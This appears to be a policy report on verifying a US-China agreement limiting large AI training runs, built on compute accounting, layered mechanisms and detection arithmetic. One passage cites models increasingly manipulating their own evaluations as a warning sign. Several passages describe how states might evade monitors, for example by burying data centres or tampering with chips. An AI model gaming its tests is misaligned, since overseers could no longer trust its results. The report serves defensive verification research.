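# Combining imperfect verification mechanisms for international AI agreements

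## What an AI agreement would ask states to prove

Verifying an international AI agreement means checking whether the states that signed it follow its rules. Those rules might limit the most powerful AI systems, or they might only require governments to report them. Responding to a breach is called enforcement, and it often falls to a separate body. In nuclear non-proliferation, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear activities. When something looks wrong, it reports the case, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to governments.

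States want verification because restraint can hurt them if a rival does not match it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that the research institute RAND released before formal peer review, points out that a careful state may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from a careless state's systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as US companies are ahead of Chinese projects. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that people in Washington who wanted a longer lead had no clear answer when asked how long would be enough. An agreement that each side could check would ease this problem, because a state that can see its rival slowing down has less need of a lead.

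Researchers borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier checks it. The verifier could be an international agency, like the IAEA, or another government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's nuclear compliance directly. In a two-sided deal, each government is both prover and verifier. Each is also responsible for the private companies on its territory, because a company could violate the agreement with or without its government's approval.

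This report's running example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor those runs to check that they meet agreed conditions. One condition might be that the developer tests the model for dangerous knowledge of biology before going further.

### Why the thing to count is compute

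AI chips are processors that firms such as Nvidia and Huawei design for training and running large models. Chips differ in speed, so people often count them in H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100. Training creates a model: thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Serving a model, or inference, means running the finished weights to answer users' requests. A group of chips' workload is the job it is doing at a given time. Verification is hard largely because the same chips can train a model in the morning and serve one in the afternoon, so a verifier who finds a data centre cannot tell from that alone what its owner uses it for.

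A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at its rated peak. If 5,000 of them train a model for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak, the total is 5,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement's rules apply. A verifier who knows how many chips a state has, how fast they are and how long they ran can use the same multiplication to calculate the most training compute the state could have used.

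Most proposals rely on that ceiling. Baker and colleagues call the approach compute accounting, in which the verifier tries to establish that compliant activities account for all large-scale use of AI chips. A verifier could in principle account for electricity, data or algorithms instead. But steelworks and cities also use a lot of electricity, so tracing all of it would mean looking into most of an economy. Data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a meaningful search for them would have to be very intrusive. AI chips are specialised, and frontier work needs thousands of them, so Baker and colleagues judge that a verifier can account for them with less intrusion. Power meters inside declared data centres can also help by showing how heavily the chips are being used, and satellite images can supplement the count.

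The paper covers only large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, and its methods may not work for anything smaller. A rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data falls within this scope, but a rule about all of the data may not, since a developer could break it with a modest amount of computation on the last few per cent. The paper also acknowledges that frontier AI may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. A threshold in FLOP is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what governments actually care about. Even perfect verification that both states had kept the rule would not establish whether it was the right rule.

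### Four claims and four ways to cheat

Compute accounting begins with declarations. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, organisations with large amounts of compute report confidentially what they own and how they use it. Declared compute means the chips and uses of chips that a state has reported to the verifier, and undeclared compute is the rest. The reports on use would have to cover model weights, data and training code, which are some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want the checking done through technology that reveals little more than a pass or a fail.

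The paper then splits the verifier's task into four subgoals, each a claim that must be true if the state is compliant. Two cover what the state has declared, and two cover what it may have left out.

*Declared uses are described truthfully.* A government could report that 20,000 chips were used to serve a chatbot throughout the spring when they were used to train a new model far above the threshold. The verifier has to be able to test descriptions of training, serving and non-AI work, because a false description of any of them could hide a forbidden training run.

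A state would have to prove that its declared uses of chips obey the rules. It can report a training run honestly, with the right number of chips and the right dates, and still violate the agreement because the developer skipped the required biology test or trained on prohibited biological sequence data. To catch this, the verifier has to examine the model and its data, since knowing which chips ran when is of little help.

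*Declared data centres have no unreported uses.* This claim would be false if a state's log left out some of the work done at a data centre, even if every entry in the log were true. For example, a state might report ten weeks of work at a data centre that ran for sixteen, and attribute the other six weeks to maintenance.

A state would have to prove that it has *no unreported data centres*, because forbidden training could run on chips that appear in no declaration. These chips may be in an unmarked building on a military base or in an undeclared hall of a known data centre. Baker and colleagues also count as an unreported data centre any collection of thousands of undeclared chips that one owner has spread over many sites.

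Together, the four claims rule out every way to break the agreement with a large training run. If a run is declared, the first two claims establish that the state has described it truthfully and that it obeys the rules. If a run is undeclared, it must have used either declared chips or undeclared ones, and the last two claims exclude both. If any one of the four claims is missing, a state has a way to violate the agreement, however good the checks on the other three.

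For the same reason, a verification regime's average detection rate is a poor guide to how good it is. Suppose a verifier would catch a false description, a broken condition or an unreported use nine times in ten, but a hidden data centre only twice in ten. A prover who mainly wants to avoid being caught will build the hidden data centre, so the regime's chance of detecting a violation is about two in ten. More inspectors at the declared sites would not change that figure. Baker and colleagues treat this weakest-link rule as an approximation. It can fail, for example, if a secret data centre costs so much that the prover prefers a cheaper and riskier route, which helps the verifier.

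The other exception helps the prover, who can divide a violation among several subgoals. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a state performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP in unreported hours at a declared site and another 6 × 10^24 at a hidden site. Together they exceed the threshold, though neither does alone. The paper's remedy is a buffer. The verifier looks for anything above half the threshold for each subgoal, so two undetected parts can't add up to a full violation. But the verifier must then detect smaller violations, which are hard to distinguish from statistical noise using the random sampling and approximation that verifiers have often relied on.

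Some agreements could work with fewer checks. A state that only wanted to show that it had run a particular test on a particular model would be making a positive claim about one use of its chips, and the verifier would not need to search the country for others. The US-China example needs all four checks because it includes a negative claim, that neither side has trained a large model without declaring it. Verification also has to work even if the verifier never sees a secret training run in progress. A prover might refuse access to a building, for example. Nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that such a refusal indicates a violation, and an AI agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach.

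Mechanisms are the methods and devices that help check one or more of the claims, such as a seal on a server, an interview, or a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues identify more than twenty and arrange them in six layers, each of which would cover all four subgoals.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

A company that hides a training run from its own government has to deceive an authority that can search its offices, read its contracts and prosecute its managers, but a government that hides one from a foreign verifier holds those powers itself. The paper's standard is therefore that methods should work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing. A "well-resourced state" in this sense has four advantages.

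It controls territory, so it decides who enters a building and can close off an area for reasons of national security. It has a hold over suppliers. A verifier might like to rely on a security feature inside the AI chips themselves, but if the prover's own industry designed the chips, the verifier must also worry about what else the designers put in. This is a live concern with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, while China built up a chip industry of its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). (He thought that industry probably many years behind.)

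The state also has power over engineers who might report a secret project. It can classify their work and prosecute them for talking about it, which is a worse threat than losing a job. Its intelligence services can attack the verifier's equipment, recruit its inspectors and try to find out what the verifier already knows.

Chips abroad complicate the two-party example further. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in a third country, which neither the US nor China controls. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this kind of remote access on 16 November, but export rules only restrict the practice, and a verifier would still not know what the remaining customers are running. Baker and colleagues conclude that every state that hosts large-scale compute would have to make its own commitments.

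### The talks as of December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but they have not published any commitments that either side could verify by inspecting the other.

The current round of diplomacy took shape in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two countries had just held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their official statements nearly match, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The White House gave no starting date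 for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, he was not looking to open American AI up to China.

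VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was still not operating by mid-November and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the next talks would cover ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. Shared test methods would help a verifier, who cannot check whether a model meets a condition until both sides agree on how to measure it.

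When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails", a departure from his insistence that regulation would hand the AI race to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details on what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would draft them.

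The most specific result is the presidents' agreement, as Bessent described it on 20 November, that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. It extends a November 2024 pledge by Joe Biden and Xi that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay with people. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control in general and no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be ...* added in late November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

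Compute accounting would not fill that gap. Whether an officer approved a strike depends on orders and procedures, and the AI in a narrow military system may use far less compute than any threshold a treaty would set. In this respect, the promise that Trump and Xi have made is harder to check than the one in the running example, which concerns thousands of chips in large buildings.

As of early December, the presidents were days away from their fourth meeting this year, around the G20 summit in Miami. Relations between the two militaries had warmed somewhat, but a memorandum on preventing accidents between them was progressing slowly because US administration officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

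If the talks ever reach limits on AI training, negotiators will have to decide how to handle verification methods that all have gaps. One view is that several partial mechanisms, chosen so that each covers weaknesses in the others, can make cheating too risky or too slow to be worthwhile. Another is that no deal is safe until verification is close to certain, because one successful breach could give the cheater an irreversible advantage. Others doubt that states would get as far as this choice, because they think any inspection thorough enough to be effective would expose secrets that no state will give up.

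## The case for combining partial mechanisms

People who favour combining partial mechanisms accept that a determined state could probably defeat any one of them, but doubt that it could defeat all of them at once for as long as a large training run takes. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare such a regime to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

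The Swiss cheese model comes from the study of accidents, where holes in successive layers of defense line up by chance. A state that intends to cheat will search for a path through the holes. Anyone arguing for combining mechanisms therefore has to explain why such a path would be hard to find and hard to keep open.

### What a secret training run leaves behind

Suppose one of the two governments in the running example wants to train a frontier model without telling the other. It will need chips, somewhere to put them, electricity, skilled staff and several months. Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Even 100,000 H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

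All of these needs leave traces, and Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods of detecting them. Customs records may show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres could use, and banks may notice the payments. Satellites can photograph specialised cooling units. Because chips turn their electricity into heat, infrared cameras may detect a data centre even if its owner has disguised the building. Anyone who can measure the energy going into a site can estimate roughly how many FLOP it performs, although these estimates may be precise enough to reveal only large violations.

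For now, a frontier AI project also involves hundreds of people who know something about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting anyone at Microsoft, which helped design the infrastructure. Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues, who counted the names, add that such lists probably leave out the workers who build and maintain data centres. AI systems that write code may reduce these numbers.

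A trace becomes useful when the verifier can compare it with a declaration. Economists, for example, compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested from the mismatch that the growth figures were too high. A verifier could similarly compare the data centres a state has declared with the chips and electricity it seems to be consuming.

Wasil and colleagues also describe ways around these methods. A state could bury its data centre, or put it inside a power plant, where its power use would not stand out. It could buy through shell companies, rely on older or domestically made chips, and keep the staff small. But avoiding one mechanism often makes a state easier to detect by another. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that builds under water to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before. That company's employees might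 talk. Burying the site would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open. Older chips are slower, so the project needs more of them and more power.

The same is true of technical devices. To get around a security feature inside an AI chip, a state needs people who can find a flaw in the design, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into a factory. A specialist with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip. The change has to pass several rounds of approval, and it leaves a paper trail. So mechanisms that rely on people can catch some violations themselves and also make the technical mechanisms harder to defeat.

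### Why one success may be enough

A state that cheats has to evade every mechanism that covers its method of cheating, and keep evading them until its project ends, because the verifier needs only one of them to work.

A mechanism too crude to prove a violation can still be worth having, provided that the parties have agreed on how to respond to an ambiguous finding. An unexplained source of heat or an inconsistent answer in an interview does not establish guilt, but it gives the verifier somewhere to look. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly burdensome responses to such findings. The verifier could ask for an explanation, open a focused investigation, or demand more intrusive checks in that one place. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary pause in the use of the chips concerned or impose partial penalties.

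Using different kinds of mechanism also lets a verifier keep monitoring a state that refuses inspections. Wasil and colleagues sort their methods by whose cooperation each one requires. Satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence need no permission from the suspected state, but inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers do. Chips that report their own location or use would require the major manufacturers to follow agreed hardware rules.

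Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could publish the details of some mechanisms, so that outsiders can test them and both sides can trust them, and keep other details confidential. A state planning a violation would then have to allow for detection methods it didn't know about.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies heavily on this reasoning. It proposes that inspectors work alongside the employees of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. It argues that, with enough of these simple checks, attempting an unapproved training run would be like trying to take off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison suits declared data centres, but inspectors at those sites will not find a hidden one.

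### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers that a combined regime could contain, drawing on existing research and 18 interviews with specialists. Three layers are technical and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it involves | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Security functions inside AI chips record what the chips do | Fullest view of the chips' code and data | The verifier may not trust the chips' makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
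| Network taps | Separate devices read data passing between chips | Operators could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of declared work | Operators could add them to existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
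| Interviews | The verifier questions staff | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | May work without the prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A complete layer could in principle verify the whole agreement by itself, but a technical layer needs several mechanisms to do so. In the sensor layer, for example, power meters can reveal unreported work at a declared data centre, but they cannot confirm that a state has described a declared training run truthfully. Baker and colleagues therefore add trusted chips that re-run random parts of the declared work and compare the results. These chips can also carry out required tests, such as the biology test in the running example. Because meters cannot detect work on chips they aren't attached to,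 the verifier also tracks samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. A whistleblower programme does not need to combine mechanisms in this way, because an employee can report any kind of violation.

The count of six is slightly too high for hidden data centres. One way the technical layers can deal with them is with chips or servers that refuse to run work that breaks the rules. But the verifier would first have to find the factories that make the chips, and perhaps older data centres too, probably with the help of people and satellite images. If the verifier misses a factory, the locks won't help with the chips made there. Baker and colleagues accept that chips with such locks are therefore only partly redundant with the other layers.

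The paper identifies another 15 mechanisms as supplements, including satellite images, financial audits, cameras in data centres, inspections of suspected hidden sites and workload classifiers. Each is either too limited to settle any of the four subgoals or clearly possible to evade. For instance, a workload classifier may be able to distinguish training from serving by the pattern of power use, but this information is too coarse to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. It can still help inspectors decide when to look more closely.

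Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, including a range of ways to cheat, but many of the devices involved do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. They expect that states will probably be able to circumvent all three technical layers until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. States could set up the other three layers, which rely on people, with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well those would work against a determined government.

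Other researchers put more weight on what states could do soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) starts from pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Some could use existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Checking rules on AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agrees that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them if governments have the political will. This would make a workable regime possible sooner, but it would require letting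 foreign inspectors closer to the machines.

These positions are compatible, since they all depend on effort that governments have yet to make. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Baker and colleagues propose starting such a programme with pilot projects, then having world-class security teams try to break the results before manufacturing the devices in quantity.

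### A joint paper by Chinese and Western authors

If only one side's experts supported a regime of this kind, the other government would have good reason to suspect its design. On 24 November 2026, four days after Trump announced the "joint guardrails", the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) looks at lessons from past cooperation and at how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary.

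Oversight can build on existing institutions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which official bodies audit AI safety. These rely on developers to document their own systems, however, and the brief warns that outside checks are still needed.

A cryptographic proof would let a state demonstrate a fact without handing over the evidence. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, in a form that lets the other confirm that the right program ran on the right data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong makes a similar case from the Chinese side. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, which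 tools it used and what it did, and argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold them.

Compute accounting begins with infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres. A regime might need it alongside cryptographic proofs and human oversight because a proof about a declared training run gives no information about a run that the state has kept secret, so somebody still has to account for the chips. Human oversight fills a different gap. Once a proof has established that a developer ran the biology test, an experienced auditor can ask whether the test was any good.

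Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. The paper is therefore better evidence of common ground among researchers than of how well any mechanism works. That common ground still matters for the next stage, because Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

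### How weak checks add up

Nobody can yet say how often these mechanisms would catch a state that was trying to hide, so the percentages that follow are only illustrative. Suppose that three mechanisms could reveal a hidden data centre, with detection probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The state escapes only if all three miss it. If the mechanisms are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another any more or less likely, the chance of escape is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29. The chance that at least one mechanism works is therefore about 71 per cent. For any number of independent mechanisms that guard against the same violation,

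P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the detection probability of one mechanism. With p at 30 per cent throughout, the formula gives the following results.

| Number of mechanisms | Chance that at least one detects the violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 88% |

Six mechanisms can together catch a cheat almost nine times in ten, even if each catches only 30 per cent of what the earlier ones miss. But the gains shrink, from 21 percentage points for the second mechanism to 5 for the sixth. Reaching 95 per cent would take nine mechanisms, and reaching 99 per cent would take thirteen.

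Independence is a strong assumption. A security service that frightens employees out of contacting a whistleblower programme may also frighten them into lying in interviews, which would make the true chance of detection lower than the formula gives.

The formula also overstates the chance of detection when each mechanism covers a different kind of violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, would limit training with FLOP thresholds and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Suppose that chip tracking would expose a hidden data centre 60 per cent of the time, and that the checks on use would expose a forbidden run at a declared data centre equally often. A state would then have a 60 per cent chance of being caught, because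 it would face only the tracking if it hid its data centre and only the checks on use if it used a declared one. The formula would give 84 per cent because it assumes that the state faces both.

So there are two calculations to do. Mechanisms that cover the same subgoal combine through the formula. Across subgoals, the weakest-link rule applies. Imagine that a verifier has twelve mechanisms, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting the violation it covers, and distributes them like this:

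| Subgoal | Mechanisms | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are described truthfully | 6 | 88% |
| Declared uses obey the rules | 3 | 66% |
| Declared data centres have no unreported uses | 2 | 51% |
| There are no unreported data centres | 1 | 30% |

A well-informed cheat will build an unreported data centre, so the regime's detection probability is 30 per cent. Adding a seventh mechanism to the first subgoal would raise detection there from 88 to 92 per cent but leave the regime's detection probability at 30 per cent. Adding the same mechanism to the search for unreported data centres instead would raise the regime's detection probability to 51 per cent. If the verifier had spread the original twelve mechanisms evenly, three to a subgoal, it would have had a 66 per cent chance of detecting cheating by any route.

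In practice, a verifier can't always reassign a mechanism from one subgoal to another. A power meter on a declared server can't find a secret building. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are more flexible because each can help with any subgoal. This also explains why Baker and colleagues analyze verification in layers. A new device that checks only declared training runs may leave the regime no stronger than before, but a complete new layer raises the probability of detection for every subgoal, including the weakest.

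The arithmetic also shows roughly how much depends on the unfinished research. If all six layers worked independently and each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation of any kind, the regime would catch a cheat 88 per cent of the time. If the cheat could reliably circumvent the three technical layers, leaving only the three that rely on people, the figure would fall to 66 per cent.

### How time works against the cheat

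Large training runs take months, so the verifier has more than one chance to detect a violation. Suppose the verifier's combined efforts give it a 20 per cent chance of detecting a particular violation each month. If the months are independent, the probability that the violation goes undetected for six months is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, which gives the verifier about a 74 per cent chance of detecting it in that time.

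Partial mechanisms can make cheating slow as well as risky, because a state that uses fewer chips to avoid detection needs more time to perform the same number of FLOP. If halving the chips also halves the monthly chance of detection, from 20 to 10 per cent, the project takes twelve months instead of six. The state's total chance of being caught is then about 72 per cent, hardly lower than before, and its model arrives six months later. Doubling the chips instead would let it finish in three months, but the project would be more visible.

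The calculation favours a cheating state if the chance of detection falls faster than the size of the project. Below a certain size, a data centre may not stand out in satellite images or power statistics, so a state that can stay under that size has a reason to accept a slower project. The monthly checks are also not fully independent. If satellites miss an underground hall in January because the rock above it hides the heat, they will probably miss it in June too. In the extreme case, where every check gives the same result, the detection probability after six months is still 20 per cent.

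The timing of detection also matters. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be early as well as reliable, so that other states learn of a violation before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. In the six-month example, the chance of detection is only 49 per cent by the halfway point and 74 per cent by the end, so roughly one secret training run in four would finish undetected.

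## The case for refusing a deal until verification is close to certain

In the example above, about one secret training run in four would finish undetected. People who favour combining mechanisms think a three-in-four chance of being caught would deter most governments. Their critics think no government should risk its security on those odds, but disagree among themselves about whether better odds would be acceptable.

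### What the sceptics would accept

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any deal in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the US think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as fast as it can. They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero", so better inspections would probably not persuade them.

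*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, another US think tank, advises negotiators to keep talking but avoid binding commitments and even "verifiable metrics". R Street supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and work towards a consensus on military AI. It worries that the finance officials who lead the American side might agree to commitments or metrics because they look like results from a summit. The official talks have so far stayed within the limits R Street recommends. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the new dialogue and incident channel are not arms control because they have no verification or enforcement.

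Jeremie and Edouard Harris come closest to the position that a deal should wait for better verification. The brothers, who founded Gladstone AI and wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, warned against trusting China in an interview with Daniel Faggella, *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*. They also discussed tamper-proof chips as a way to check compliance. Later, in July 2026, Jeremie Harris said that a treaty was starting to look necessary, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. It would have to be enforceable and verifiable, which he called "very hard". He saw the alternative as disrupting China's AI industry by means short of open war.

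In October he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that any deal must ensure that China stops, but that no technology available today can confirm this with confidence. He also called a treaty a non-starter, because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect Trump and Xi to reach an agreement directly with each other after an AI disaster that kills people.

The Harrises interviewed leading arms control negotiators for their report *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. In Shapira's summary, no treaty will happen if things continue as they are. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a similar gap in expectations between AI safety researchers and people who have negotiated with China. It is sceptical of "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029. The negotiators' pessimism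 is good evidence about how likely a treaty is, but arms control experience is weaker evidence about whether an AI treaty would be safe if the two governments signed one.

Both think tanks also doubt that there is anything to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg observe that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". R Street finds no equivalent in AI of naval tonnage. These are strong objections to a rule about how people use a finished model. They are weaker against a rule about training runs, since a verifier can count chips and the hours they run. Dodge and Hochberg do include chip-hours among the things that inspectors cannot limit, but they examine none of the proposed methods. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this claim.)

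### Would open societies keep the rules more faithfully?

Dodge and Hochberg mainly argue that a treaty would bind the United States more than China. American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They point to China's record on trade agreements, to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

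Seth Center, who led the US delegation at the 2024 US-China AI talks in Geneva, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had been courteous but had sought geopolitical advantage. Since then, he has seen more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously and Chinese leaders speak about them more openly. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites mixed figures from the research group Concordia AI. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. This evidence does not establish that Beijing would cheat on an agreement it had signed, but it gives Washington little reason to take compliance on trust.

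China is suspicious of the United States too. When Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, he also advocated blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Chinese state media denounced the slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI development. It puts China's computing power at an estimated one-seventh of America's. Dodge and Hochberg assume that the United States would comply with a deal, but a Chinese negotiator would want that verified.

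The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that drafted one of the proposed agreements mentioned earlier, distinguishes verification from enforcement in its answer to the charge that China would cheat. The distinction weakens the Versailles example in particular. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act. More certain verification would not have changed what those governments knew about the violations, so the example supports settling penalties before signing rather than waiting for better inspections.

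To enforce a deal, the institute proposes sanctions at first and, if necessary, the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure. It expects leaders to go that far if they come to believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but it accepts that they don't believe this now. Without that belief, Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about political will are hard to dismiss.

The argument about unequal compliance also holds in a narrower form, because the same mechanisms may work better in an open society. An American company hiding a training run could be exposed by journalists, lawsuits or employees who speak to Congress. The previous section gave whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence an illustrative 30 per cent chance of detection each, or 66 per cent together. Suppose those figures hold in the United States, but fear of prosecution cuts the chance to 10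 per cent each for whistleblowers and interviews in China. With intelligence still at 30 per cent, the combined chance there is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 43 per cent. Devices attached to chips would narrow the gap, since they don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. But these devices need the most development, so the gap would be widest in the kind of regime that states could set up soonest.

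Dodge and Hochberg add that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while less scrupulous adversaries learned more. Albertson (2026) takes a different view in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*. He blames Moscow and Beijing for much of the present breakdown, but still wants a new US-Russian nuclear treaty that concentrates on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. This suggests he does not think inspections mainly helped the other side.

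### When one undetected project could be decisive

A few hidden warheads would change little between two countries that already have thousands. The worry about AI is that one hidden project might produce a system so capable that the other side could never catch up, particularly if the system could help develop its successors faster. On this view, a one-in-four chance of missing a secret training run is far too high. The Harrises' insistence on confidence makes most sense if this worry is justified.

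Dodge and Hochberg give a recent example of a sudden advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in all the major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave selected defenders access first, but Dodge and Hochberg think this only delayed the spread of the offensive capability. If a government had developed the same model in secret, it could have used the vulnerabilities before anyone began to repair them. The case shows that a secret lead could be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the lead would be permanent, because defenders can repair software once they know about its flaws.

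In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible but argues that a pact does not need it. She wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that each government concludes it is better off complying. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Such signs include AI systems doing much more of the research on new AI, or models increasingly manipulating the tests meant to evaluate them. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

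Braking early would make a decisive secret lead less likely if both sides did it. But many of Wagman's warning signs appear inside AI laboratories, and a foreign verifier would need more access to see them than to count chips. She acknowledges that independent evaluators inside a company do not solve the problem between rival governments. Sanctions would also do little to deter a state that expects its secret project to put it beyond their reach, so the verifier must catch the project before it succeeds. A later section calculates how high the chance of detection would then have to be.

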